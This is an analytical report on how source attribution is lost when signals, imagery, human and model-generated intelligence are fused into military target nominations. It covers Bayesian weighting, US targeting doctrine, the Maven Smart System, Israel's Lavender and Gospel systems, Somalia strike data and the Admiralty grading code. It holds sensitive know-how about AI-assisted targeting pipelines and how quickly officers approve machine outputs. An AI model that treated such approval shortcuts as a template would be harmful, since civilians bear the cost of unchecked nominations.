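# Loss of source attribution when several kinds of intelligence are combined into one target nomination

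## How separate intelligence reports become one target nomination

A target nomination is a formal proposal that a commander approve an attack on a named person, object or place. Armed forces rarely base one on a single report. Analysts combine intercepted communications, images, informants' accounts and, increasingly, the outputs of computer models into one estimate about the target. Practitioners call this step fusion. The approving officer, either the commander or a delegate, decides whether the strike may go ahead. This officer works mostly from the estimate and a summary of it, rather than from the raw reporting (the original intercepts, images and source reports).

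Source attribution is the record of which raw report supports which part of the estimate, where each report came from, how good it was and how old. If the record is thin, an officer may have a confident estimate but no way to find out that it depends on one informant, or that two of the reports behind it trace back to the same phone call. People can lose attribution without acting in bad faith, through ordinary and necessary work such as condensing a long folder into one slide.

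### What each kind of source can establish

Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications and other emissions, such as radar. An analyst can use an intercept to establish that a particular device transmitted at a particular time, often roughly where it was, and, if the content is readable, what the speakers said. The analyst cannot tell from the intercept alone who was using the device, whether the speaker was telling the truth, or whether the speaker meant a word like "delivery" in its everyday sense.

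Imagery from satellites, aircraft and drones is good for establishing physical facts, such as a building's position to within metres, a new wall, or a truck at the gate at 09:40. But analysts cannot see through a roof, and a truck carrying rockets under a tarpaulin looks much like one carrying pipes. A still image also captures only one moment, so an empty yard at noon is weak evidence about the yard at midnight.

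Human intelligence can reveal things a camera cannot, such as what is in a storeroom, who owns it and what they plan to do with it. But an informant who reports rockets there may have seen them or may have heard about them from a cousin, and may want money or want the owner dead. Intelligence services grade their sources for this reason.

Model inference differs from the other three because a model only computes a score from data that somebody else collected. The model might be a classifier that labels objects in images, or a program that scores phones by their pattern of calls and movements. A high score means that the new case resembles the cases that the developers labelled as positive in training. The strength of that resemblance as evidence depends on how often harmless cases also score high, which analysts can learn only by testing the model.

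### Four reports and one probability

In an invented example, analysts suspect that a walled compound stores rockets. Before any evidence arrives, they put the probability at 10%, because they think about one in ten such compounds holds rockets. Then they receive four pieces of evidence. In an intercept, a man somewhere near the compound talks about moving "the long ones". An informant reports seeing crates. A model gives the compound a high score. But an image shows washing lines and a children's swing in the yard, which points to civilian use.

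The weight of each piece is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If analysts would expect an intercept like this one at 60% of compounds that store rockets and at 10% of those that do not, its ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Similarly, the human report gets 4 (40% against 10%) and the model score gets 5 (50% against 10%). Swings and washing lines turn up at perhaps 20% of rocket stores and 60% of other compounds, so the image gets 1/3. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however vivid the report is.

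Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a probability when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Write the same line for "not H", divide the first line by the second, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, so an analyst with several reports multiplies the odds by each report's ratio in turn. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

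| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Intercept | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Human report | 4 | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| Model score | 5 | 120 to 9 | 93% |
| Image | 1/3 | 40 to 9 | 82% |

The four ratios multiply to 40, and odds of 40 to 9 are a probability of 40/49, or about 82%. If every input is right, nine of every 49 compounds with this evidence hold no rockets.

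The multiplication is valid only if receiving one report does not make another more or less likely, both among compounds that store rockets and among those that do not. If the informant talked about crates only because he had heard of the phone call, this condition is not met and the 4 is too high.

Nobody can recover the individual ratios from the combined ratio of 40. A single report with a ratio of 40 would also give 82%, and so would two reports with ratios of 8 and 5 and no swing in the yard. An approving officer who receives "82%" cannot tell these cases apart, although each should prompt different questions.

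### Why analysts combine sources at all

Taken alone, the intercept gives a 40% probability that the compound is a rocket store, the model score 36% and the human report 31%. Together, before the image comes in, they give 93%. The combined figure is so much higher because the reports' errors are independent. On the figures above, a harmless compound produces a misleading intercept one time in ten and a misleading informant report one time in ten, so it produces both only one time in a hundred. Corroboration, in the strict sense, is support from a second source whose errors are independent of the first's. But a real rocket store would produce both an intercept and an informant report only 24% of the time, so a staff that insisted on having both would miss most of the real ones.

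The benefit of independence applies to majority votes as well as to odds. If three observers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three rely on the same informant, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more observers who rely on him does not improve it.

Fusion also allows a contrary source to lower an estimate. In the example, the image lowered it from 93% to 82%, and an analyst who had only the intercept would not have known about the reduction.

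There is less measured evidence of gains in accuracy than the arithmetic might suggest. The best-known military figure is about labour. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System software, did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. This reduction in staff doesn't show how often the resulting nominations were correct, and it presumably also means that far fewer people have read the underlying reports.

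### From collection to approval in US doctrine

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the US targeting cycle into six phases, and their *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out what staff must record during the cycle. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers nomination and review, vetting, validation and prioritisation in that order. The school's reference list has a later edition of the standards, so particular fields and deadlines may have changed since 2016.

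In the first stage, collection, a linguist translates an extract from a recording, an imagery analyst describes a picture in a paragraph, and a case officer writes up a meeting. The finished report normally carries a serial number, an originator and a date. Most later readers cannot see what the writer left out, such as the inaudible half of a call or a second possible translation. Some material, such as drone video and tactical reporting, may have no serial number. The 2016 standards require staff to put this material into the electronic target folder so that reviewers can see everything the developers used.

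Next, somebody has to decide that the reports concern the same object. The informant's "house by the pump", a phone position that may be several hundred metres out, and a roof in a satellite picture become one compound with one identifier, and staff file all later work under that identifier. Software has long done part of this matching. Young, Wyckoff and Wise (2003), in *Automated targeting data fusion (ATDF)*, described a program that associated imagery, signals, acoustic data and analysts' messages as they came in, because the volume was overwhelming the people who had to read them. Doubt about the match is easily lost at this point. If the phone's margin of error covered six compounds, the intercept should have had a ratio much lower than 6 for any one of them, but the report is now filed under just one.

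Combination and target development then run together. US doctrine uses the word "nomination" twice. An early nomination puts an object forward for study, and only the late one proposes it for attack. In between, analysts describe the object, state what it does for the adversary and predict the effect of striking it. They enter each statement as a "remark" in the target database, the standing official record of sites and their military function. Three details of the remarks in the Joint Chiefs of Staff standards of 2016 matter for attribution:

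- Each remark has a confidence level. If the analyst does not pick one, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged". A later reader cannot distinguish an analyst who weighed the evidence and found it undecidable from an analyst who skipped the menu.
- Each remark opens with a "date of last information", which the standards define as the date when someone created or revised the remark. An analyst who rewords a sentence based on a three-year-old picture gives it today's date.
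- The sources go in a remark of their own. In the sample folders this is a line for the serial number, originator and date of a report. A reader can find out which reports went into the folder, but not from that line which statement each one supports.

The standards require analysts to follow a separate directive on sourcing, which requires more than the samples contain. They also provide an entry for intelligence gaps, described as "What We Don't Know", but staff can send the folder out for review without filling it in. When several commands want different wording for the same target, they must agree on one "holistic" statement for each field, though they may keep separate statements about the target's significance and the expected effect of a strike. In the other fields, the agreed statement can leave no sign of an earlier disagreement.

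In vetting, outside agencies review the intelligence. These are usually the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery) and the National Security Agency (which handles signals). They have ten working days for a routine request and 48 hours for an urgent one, with about 20 targets per session. Each agency votes, within its own discipline, on whether the folder characterises the target accurately. It can concur, concur with comments, nonconcur with reasons, or abstain because it has no relevant expertise or intelligence. If an agency does not answer, staff must not record that as an abstention and must tell the official who validates the target.

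This records dissent fairly well for anyone who reads all of it. In one sample folder, the imagery agency recommends that staff relabel an "Unidentified Area" on a graphic as a "Recreation Area" and add it to the list of collateral damage concerns, but it still votes to concur, with comment. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the NSA abstains. A staff officer who summarises this as three in favour and one abstention would be correct, but the summary would omit the recreation area. The design also has a gap, because the agencies review nine elements of the folder, from location to sourcing, but the independence of the reports from one another is not a separate element. Since each agency votes within its own discipline, no one is specifically responsible for noticing that the signals report and the human intelligence report have a common origin.

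By 2018 vetting had become optional. In that year's doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed civilian and military use, on the grounds that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky ones. This is reasonable given the shortage of analysts, but its weakness is that someone has to recognise the risk of mischaracterisation from the existing folder, before the outside check.

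During validation, the commander or a delegate decides, with a legal adviser's recommendation, whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff record who validated the target, when, in what forum and for which command. These entries show who is responsible for the decision but add no information about the evidence. A lawyer asked whether a rocket store is a lawful target has to start from the statement that the compound is a rocket store.

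Finally, the force's components nominate validated targets for attack. Staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list, which the commander or a delegate approves. The folders are too long for planners to use in bulk, so targeting staff condense them into summary briefs. The votes, restrictions and source lists remain in the database, where the approving officer could in principle look them up. The Joint Targeting School's course ends with a similar exercise, a seven-hour practical in which students prepare a board brief of recommendations for the commander to approve.

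Even the folder may contain little information about targets that turn up during operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may characterise such targets in less detail before a strike, and the 2016 standards allow for crisis operations against objects that nobody has developed to standard or vetted.

### Five things that can go missing

"Loss of attribution" covers five losses, any of which can occur without the others. The first is the loss of the source's identity. The officer has the 82% figure but does not know that it is based on an intercept, an informant, a model and an image. This loss is the most damaging because almost all the other missing information can be traced through a source's serial number.

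A record can identify a source without showing how reliable the source is or what it observed. "Human report, ratio 4" may describe an informant with ten years of accurate reporting who glimpsed some crates, or a new one who claims to have counted the rockets. An officer might want to question the second man again but not the first. Dates can also be lost. The swing in the yard is different evidence in last week's picture than in one taken before the previous family moved out, but the multiplication doesn't account for the date unless an analyst adjusts the ratio by hand.

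Dissenting evidence and dissenting opinions both disappear. Contrary evidence, like the image, survives only as a somewhat lower final figure. A contrary opinion, such as an agency's comment or a junior analyst's objection to the match, may never have been given a number.

Once reports have been combined, their independence from each other is the hardest thing to establish. An analyst with the serial numbers can reopen the reports and find their dates, their grades and often their authors' doubts. But if two agencies have talked to the same informant, they will issue two reports with different serial numbers and originators, which look exactly like corroboration on the list of sources.

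## What fusion software in military use keeps and shows to the approving officer

The US armed forces now do much of their matching, combining and nominating in one program, the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza, Lavender for people and the Gospel for buildings. Officials and vendors have said much more about how fast these systems are than about what an officer sees when approving a strike. Public knowledge of what the officer sees comes mostly from journalists' interviews with people who have used the software.

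### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Every US combatant command now uses the system that came out of it, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project and discussed it with Hendrix (2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

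In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition program in the Pentagon's budget. Press reports in September and November still described the change as ordered but not completed.

Maven puts drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Manson counted 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry sources who said the number has grown significantly since. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that his teams added new signals intelligence sources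 during the 2026 war with Iran, but he did not name them. The number of feeds is a poor guide to how much independent evidence there is, since two feeds can carry the same report.

Computer vision models search the video and images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person is supposed to confirm or reject each label. More than half of the early models' detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The models have improved, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published comparable figures for the current ones.

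CSIS describes later tools, built on language models, that let staff ask questions about documents they have uploaded or consult an assistant with access to their organisation's data. A former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. Such a pattern is difficult to attribute, because a list of all the detections behind it would not help an officer much, and a short list of the important ones would depend on the model citing its sources accurately.

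Public accounts differ on how much the language model decides. Until 2026 that model was Anthropic's Claude. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps other parts of the system work together and does not directly recommend targets. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. If the language model produces the ranking, an approving officer would need to check its reasons as well, and if another module does, the record has to identify that module.

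The Pentagon has since told its vendors to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In May it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. These changes matter for attribution because an investigator who gives the same reports to a different model may get a different summary. Nobody can recover the summary the officer read unless the software saved it.

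US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and about 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Manson says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). None of these figures measures how many nominations officers rejected. Stanley also told Congress that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but did not specify which steps those seconds cover.

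### Whether Maven keeps links to the raw reports

The software probably does keep source attributions, at least in part. Manson told Hendrix that people had told her these systems could improve accountability, because every piece of data has a tag and everything can be traced. She did not say that she had seen this work.

Palantir says that the Ontology in its commercial software, the layer that links data to real objects and actions, automatically captures a "decision lineage" that records when a user made a decision, which version of the data it rested on and which application the user worked in. In slides for its Foundry product, Palantir promises "full provenance". Unpublished Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS describes the Palantir Platform as the basis of Maven, so Maven may well have similar features. But there seems to be no public description of what Maven saves for each nomination.

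If the software saved everything Palantir promises and the walled compound from the earlier example went through it, an officer who clicked on "82%" could find the intercept report, the informant's report, the model score and the image, each with a date. That would restore the identity of the sources, but the officer would see the source grades only if somebody had entered them, and an analyst's objection only if somebody had written it down. The officer could not learn from the lineage that the informant was repeating what he had heard about the phone call, because lineage software tracks files within a system, and the two men talked before either file existed.

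The lineage also goes back only as far as the data first loaded into the system. Defense One reports that Maven generates potential targets partly by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. If a nomination starts from an old database entry, even a complete lineage leads the officer no further than that entry. The entry could still be years out of date, as apparently happened with the school in Minab.

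Even if every piece of data has a tag and investigators have all the inputs on file, they may still not know which inputs drove a model's score. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce substantially different outputs. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that he also said it can be difficult to reconstruct how a more complex system produced a particular recommendation.

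### What the approving officer sees and has to open

The Pentagon's public demonstrations offer the best view of the screen. In the sequence that CSIS describes, a user selects a target that the software has detected and compares available weapons nearby by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects on video. These comparisons are all about how to hit the target. Either somebody has already decided whether it is a target, or the evidence is on a screen that the demonstration leaves out.

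The display can also be very small. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that, in trials of Palantir's software, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on using a phone or tablet. A company representative described another case, in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire control computer and the pilot confirms the engagement just by releasing the missile. A phone can carry a link to a target folder, but few people would choose to read the folder on a phone.

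In 2022 the US passed some targets to Ukraine with even less source information. The XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to find targets it called "points of interest", typically about 70 on a busy day and 267 on the busiest. Kraus reports that the packages sent to Ukraine often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans may have kept all the links to the sources in their own records. A Ukrainian officer with only those three items could check the location against Ukrainian sources, but could not tell whether the Americans had found it from a satellite image or an intercept, or whether the check was independent of that source.

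Officers also describe approving detections very quickly. One artillery officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, this officer had been sceptical at first and could see little of why the machine had flagged each item. The clicks apparently confirmed potential targets at an early stage, before anybody decided on a strike. They can still harm attribution, because each click turns a model's label into one that a person has confirmed, and an approving officer further along may not know that the confirmation took a second.

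Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that Maven's designers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a person. Software was replacing people at three of them, and at another a person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike, but an officer who makes only that decision relies on earlier steps that fewer people have looked at.

Officers may not have time to follow the links that the software stores. If each nomination has four raw reports, like the compound, and an officer needs three minutes for each, reading them takes 12 minutes per nomination. At 1,000 nominations a day, that is 200 hours of reading, which would occupy roughly 17 officers on 12-hour shifts who do nothing else. At 5,000 a day, it would occupy about 83. A command could find that many officers, and staff can review many targets months before a war starts, so the strike rate on the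 first day does not prove that anybody skipped the reading. But if the command assigns three officers to the task, most of the links will go unopened before the strike, however well the software preserves them, and their main users will be investigators afterward.

Maven could give analysts more time to read raw reports, but the drop from 2,000 targeting staff to 20, mentioned earlier, suggests that much of the time saved went into smaller teams instead. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven at the start, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. The software's defenders can therefore argue that people have more time to think if Maven does most of the gathering. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no measurement of rigour.

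No public rule seems to specify what an officer must open before approving a target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that phrase does not require the officer to read the underlying reports. Maven's administrators could perhaps keep the approve button inactive until the officer had opened those reports, but whether they do is unknown. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", since the person pressing it may lack the information or the time to challenge a recommendation. Manson told Hendrix that judging this would require the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

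### Lavender and the Gospel

The testimony about Israel's systems goes further, because officers have described their own review times. *Lavender* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, draws on his interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program that scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely the person is to be a militant. The program is trained on data about people the army has already labelled as militants, and its scores draw on features such as frequent changes of phone or membership of a chat group with a known militant. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

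About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that around 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or why the machine had chosen each name. If the 90% held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on it. To work out which ones, an officer would have needed the evidence on each person.

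One officer reviewed dozens of targets a day, spent about 20 seconds on each, and felt he had "zero added value" beyond a stamp of approval. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man. He said it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which implies that he could listen to a recording. He therefore apparently had access to at least one piece of raw reporting, but used it only to check the target's sex.

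The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement that *The Guardian* published in full in April 2024. The military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

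These accounts conflict over what Lavender is. Their descriptions of review could both be true, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. A database that cross-references sources must hold some kind of pointer to them, so the military's description suggests that the links existed. The officers are a small, anonymous group and may have seen only part of the process. But the military has not published a picture of the screen, or review times or access logs that would contradict them.

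The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 fighting, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Abraham's *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) quotes a source who said that a person looks over the Gospel's targets before each attack but need not spend a lot of time on them. The military has said that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is real evidence if the analyst reached a view from the raw reports before seeing the recommendation, but it shows very little if the analyst saw the recommendation first and had a minute to respond. The public record does not show which order is usual, or what analysts have to open.

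### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Machine detections might put civilians at greater risk if officers approve them without checking the underlying evidence, or make civilians safer if the detections are better than what people had before. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept tried to find out which in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017, when Maven arrived there, with those in the two years after. The first three rows below are Airwars' figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

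| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, a gap of that size could occur by chance perhaps one time in five.

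Earlier in 2017 the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia by designating them an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Under the new rules, US forces could attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group Al Shabab, without showing that the person threatened the United States, and fewer agencies had to vet a strike beforehand (The Nation's *Death From Above* describes both changes). The administration also moved approval to lower ranks and used more private contractors. These changes could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike even if Maven contributed nothing.

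December 2017 is also a doubtful starting date for Maven's effect. The first operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and Kraus quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". Its labels flickered on and off because the model classified each video frame separately. Operators started using it again only after a specialist came to help them adjust it, so some of the strikes in the "after" column presumably had nothing to do with Maven. The Airwars counts also include alleged strikes that the US has not confirmed, and according to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, careless use of Airwars' Somalia data can lead to wrong conclusions about trends.

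The investigation concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which seems right. It does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures to support this.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven. They could then compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules, which would remove much of the effect of the 2017 policy changes. They would still have to account for whether commanders used Maven for harder or easier targets. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years, and its budget is classified. Researchers can therefore only compare periods, which mixes the software's effect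 with the effects of anything else that changed in late 2017.

AI's part in a strike can stay hidden for years, even when the strike attracts close attention. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi writes that Maven's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026. Until then, journalists looking into the strike had no reason to ask how the model had labelled the vehicle, or what the commander had seen besides the label.

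## Source grades and what is lost when they become numerical weights

A model's output is already a number when it reaches the people or software that combine sources. An informant's report usually comes with a source grade such as B2, which somebody has to convert into a number before it can enter a calculation like the one for the walled compound. The grade records how good the source and the report seemed to the person who handled them, and much of that information can be lost in the conversion.

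### The Admiralty Code

The usual grading system is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. It grades the source with a letter and the report with a number.

| Letter | Source | Number | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
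| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's past record, so a new source gets an F however convincing the story is. The number depends on how well the report fits with everything else the analyst knows. NATO doctrine, as quoted in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024), holds that the two "must be considered independently of each other". They are kept separate because an excellent source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth. A reader who sees A5 or E1 can spot this unusual mismatch between source and report, which a single overall grade would hide.

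The definitions behind the numbers cause two problems for anyone who calculates with them. First, a report gets a 1 only if other independent sources confirm it, so a 1 already includes evidence from other reports. Suppose an analyst doubles the informant's likelihood ratio from 4 to 8 because the intercept supports him, and then also multiplies by the intercept's own ratio of 6. This counts the intercept twice, and the probability that the compound holds rockets comes out at 90% instead of 82%. Second, in the NATO wording that Icard reproduces, a 4 is for a report that is possible but on which there is no other information. The first true report of something new can therefore be graded "doubtfully true" just because nobody else has noticed it yet.

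### How officers assign and read the grades

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the grades that US Army intelligence staff gave to reports during field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the 695 grades that Icard tabulates from the study, 608 (87%) paired a letter with the corresponding number, as in A1, B2 or C3, and 518 were B2.

Officers who gave nearly everything a B and a 2 would produce many matches even if they judged the letter and the number separately. The other 177 grades are therefore more informative. Of these, 90 also matched, and none was a C2. This strongly suggests that officers let one half of the grade influence the other.

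Analysts who derived a report's accuracy number from its source's reliability letter may have had a good reason. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, points out that when an analyst knows nothing else about a report, the best estimate of its truth is the source's record. But a number derived from the letter adds no information, and a program that treats it as separate evidence will produce overconfident estimates.

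Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, criticised the code in 2019 for its imprecise criteria. They also suggested that B2 is popular because it is an "accountability sweet spot", which lets an officer signal that a report is worth reading without seeming overconfident or uncritical. If they are right, some B2s reflect the officer's caution more than the source.

Training does not seem to fix the problem easily. In a follow-up study that Samet describes, officers on an intelligence course chose a different letter from the instructors about 15% of the time and a different number 49% of the time. Giving them a flow diagram for the decision did not help.

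Samet studied how US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the grades. He tested them in two sessions two weeks apart. Forty-nine attended both, and he excluded 12 whose answers were incoherent, which left 37. In one task he told them that a report predicted an attack on their camp, gave them the report's grade and asked for the probability that the attack would happen.

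When the captains saw only a letter, their average answers were 0.86 for A, 0.73 for B, 0.57 for C, 0.36 for D and 0.18 for E. But individual answers varied widely, from 0.40 to 0.80 for C (and likewise for 3) and from about 0.15 to 0.70 for D. The captains agreed much more on the order of the grades. When Samet ranked each captain's probabilities for the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the average correlation between two captains was 0.89. The code seems to convey fairly clearly which of two reports is better, but not how likely either is to be true.

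The captains also relied more on the number than on the letter. Samet gave them 100 pairs of reports in which one had the better letter and the other the better number. They chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. A drop of two letter grades lowered the probabilities they assigned about as much as a drop of one number grade. When he asked them to guess one grade from the other, only ten of the 37 treated letter and number as unrelated, and 24 said they could not truly judge the two independently.

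A more recent study, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), found a different balance between letter and number. In it, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts rated graded information on scales from 0 to 100. Both groups gave higher ratings when either half of the grade was better. The analysts rated E1 information as somewhat more likely to be accurate than A5, but rated A3 about the same as C1, and C5 about the same as E3. The non-experts showed no clear preference on accuracy in any of these pairs. When rating trustworthiness, the analysts gave more weight to the letter in all three comparisons, and the non-experts did so in two.

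Kelly and colleagues showed people only the grades, whereas Samet's captains had a specific attack to think about, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a developer who wants to copy how officers weigh the two halves of a grade has no single pattern to follow.

Kelly and colleagues also asked many of their questions twice to see whether people would repeat their answers. An earlier study had found that people were less consistent when a grade's letter and number conflicted, as in A5. The new experiments did not support this, and the analysts were least consistent on grades that matched, such as A1. However, the result depends on how researchers score inconsistency, so it remains unclear whether conflicting grades confuse readers.

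### Conversion by lookup table

The simplest way to turn a grade into a number is to use a table. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one for targeting, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published one for warnings about cyberattacks. Its *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) applies the Admiralty numbers to technical signs of an attack, such as a pattern that a security program can search for. The scores are below, next to the average probabilities that Samet's captains gave for the same grades.

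| Number | Wording | Samet's captains, average | CISA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | 93 | 90 |
| 2 | Probably true | 79 | 70 |
| 3 | Possibly true | 61 | 50 |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | 38 | 30 |
| 5 | Improbable | 21 | 10 |

CISA's scores are evenly spaced, and each represents a range of about 20 points. They are lower than the captains' averages in every row. Neither column measures how often reports with these grades turn out to be true, which is what a program would need.

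The table omits the letter that grades the source. CISA tells recipients to score a warning without considering the reputation of whoever submitted it. This makes sense for an automated exchange, because a well-known company can submit a bad warning and an unknown company can submit a good one. But a reader who has only the score cannot tell whether the source has a track record.

The numbers have also changed meaning. CISA's program runs a series of checks on each attack pattern. If the pattern has appeared on the organisation's own networks, the program labels it "confirmed" and scores it 90. If only another outside source supports it, the program labels it "possibly true" and scores it 50, although the same support could earn a 1 under the Admiralty definitions. A pattern that passes none of the checks scores 30. An analyst trained on the Admiralty code could easily misread these labels.

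Converting a number back into a grade is worse. In 2016, members of OASIS, a standards body, discussed confidence scores for the data format that CISA uses (OASIS, 2016). One of them described a user who marks a report "high" in one program, which stores it as 100. A second program then displays the 100 as an Admiralty 1, which means that other sources have confirmed the report, although perhaps none has. Another member objected that the Admiralty code cannot be converted to a single score because it grades two different things.

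A developer could try to keep both halves by giving each a value and multiplying. Suppose an A is worth 0.9 and a 4 is worth 0.4, while a D is worth 0.45 and a 2 is worth 0.8. Then:

A4: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

D2: 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36

An approving officer cannot recover the grade from 0.36, but the A4 and D2 reports call for different checks. For the A4, the officer would want to know how a trusted source got information that nothing else supports, because the source might have been the first to see something new or might be repeating hearsay. For the D2, the officer would worry that a poor source agrees with the other reports because he has heard what they contain.

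Multiplication is also hard to justify for estimating whether a report is true. It suits two separate conditions that must both hold, but the letter and the number are two pieces of evidence about the same thing. Samet's captains gave 0.86 for an A alone and 0.93 for a 1 alone. The product is 0.80, which is lower than either, whereas the captains sensibly gave an A1 report 0.96. They also gave about 0.55 for an A4 and 0.64 for a D2, two grades that multiplication treats as equal.

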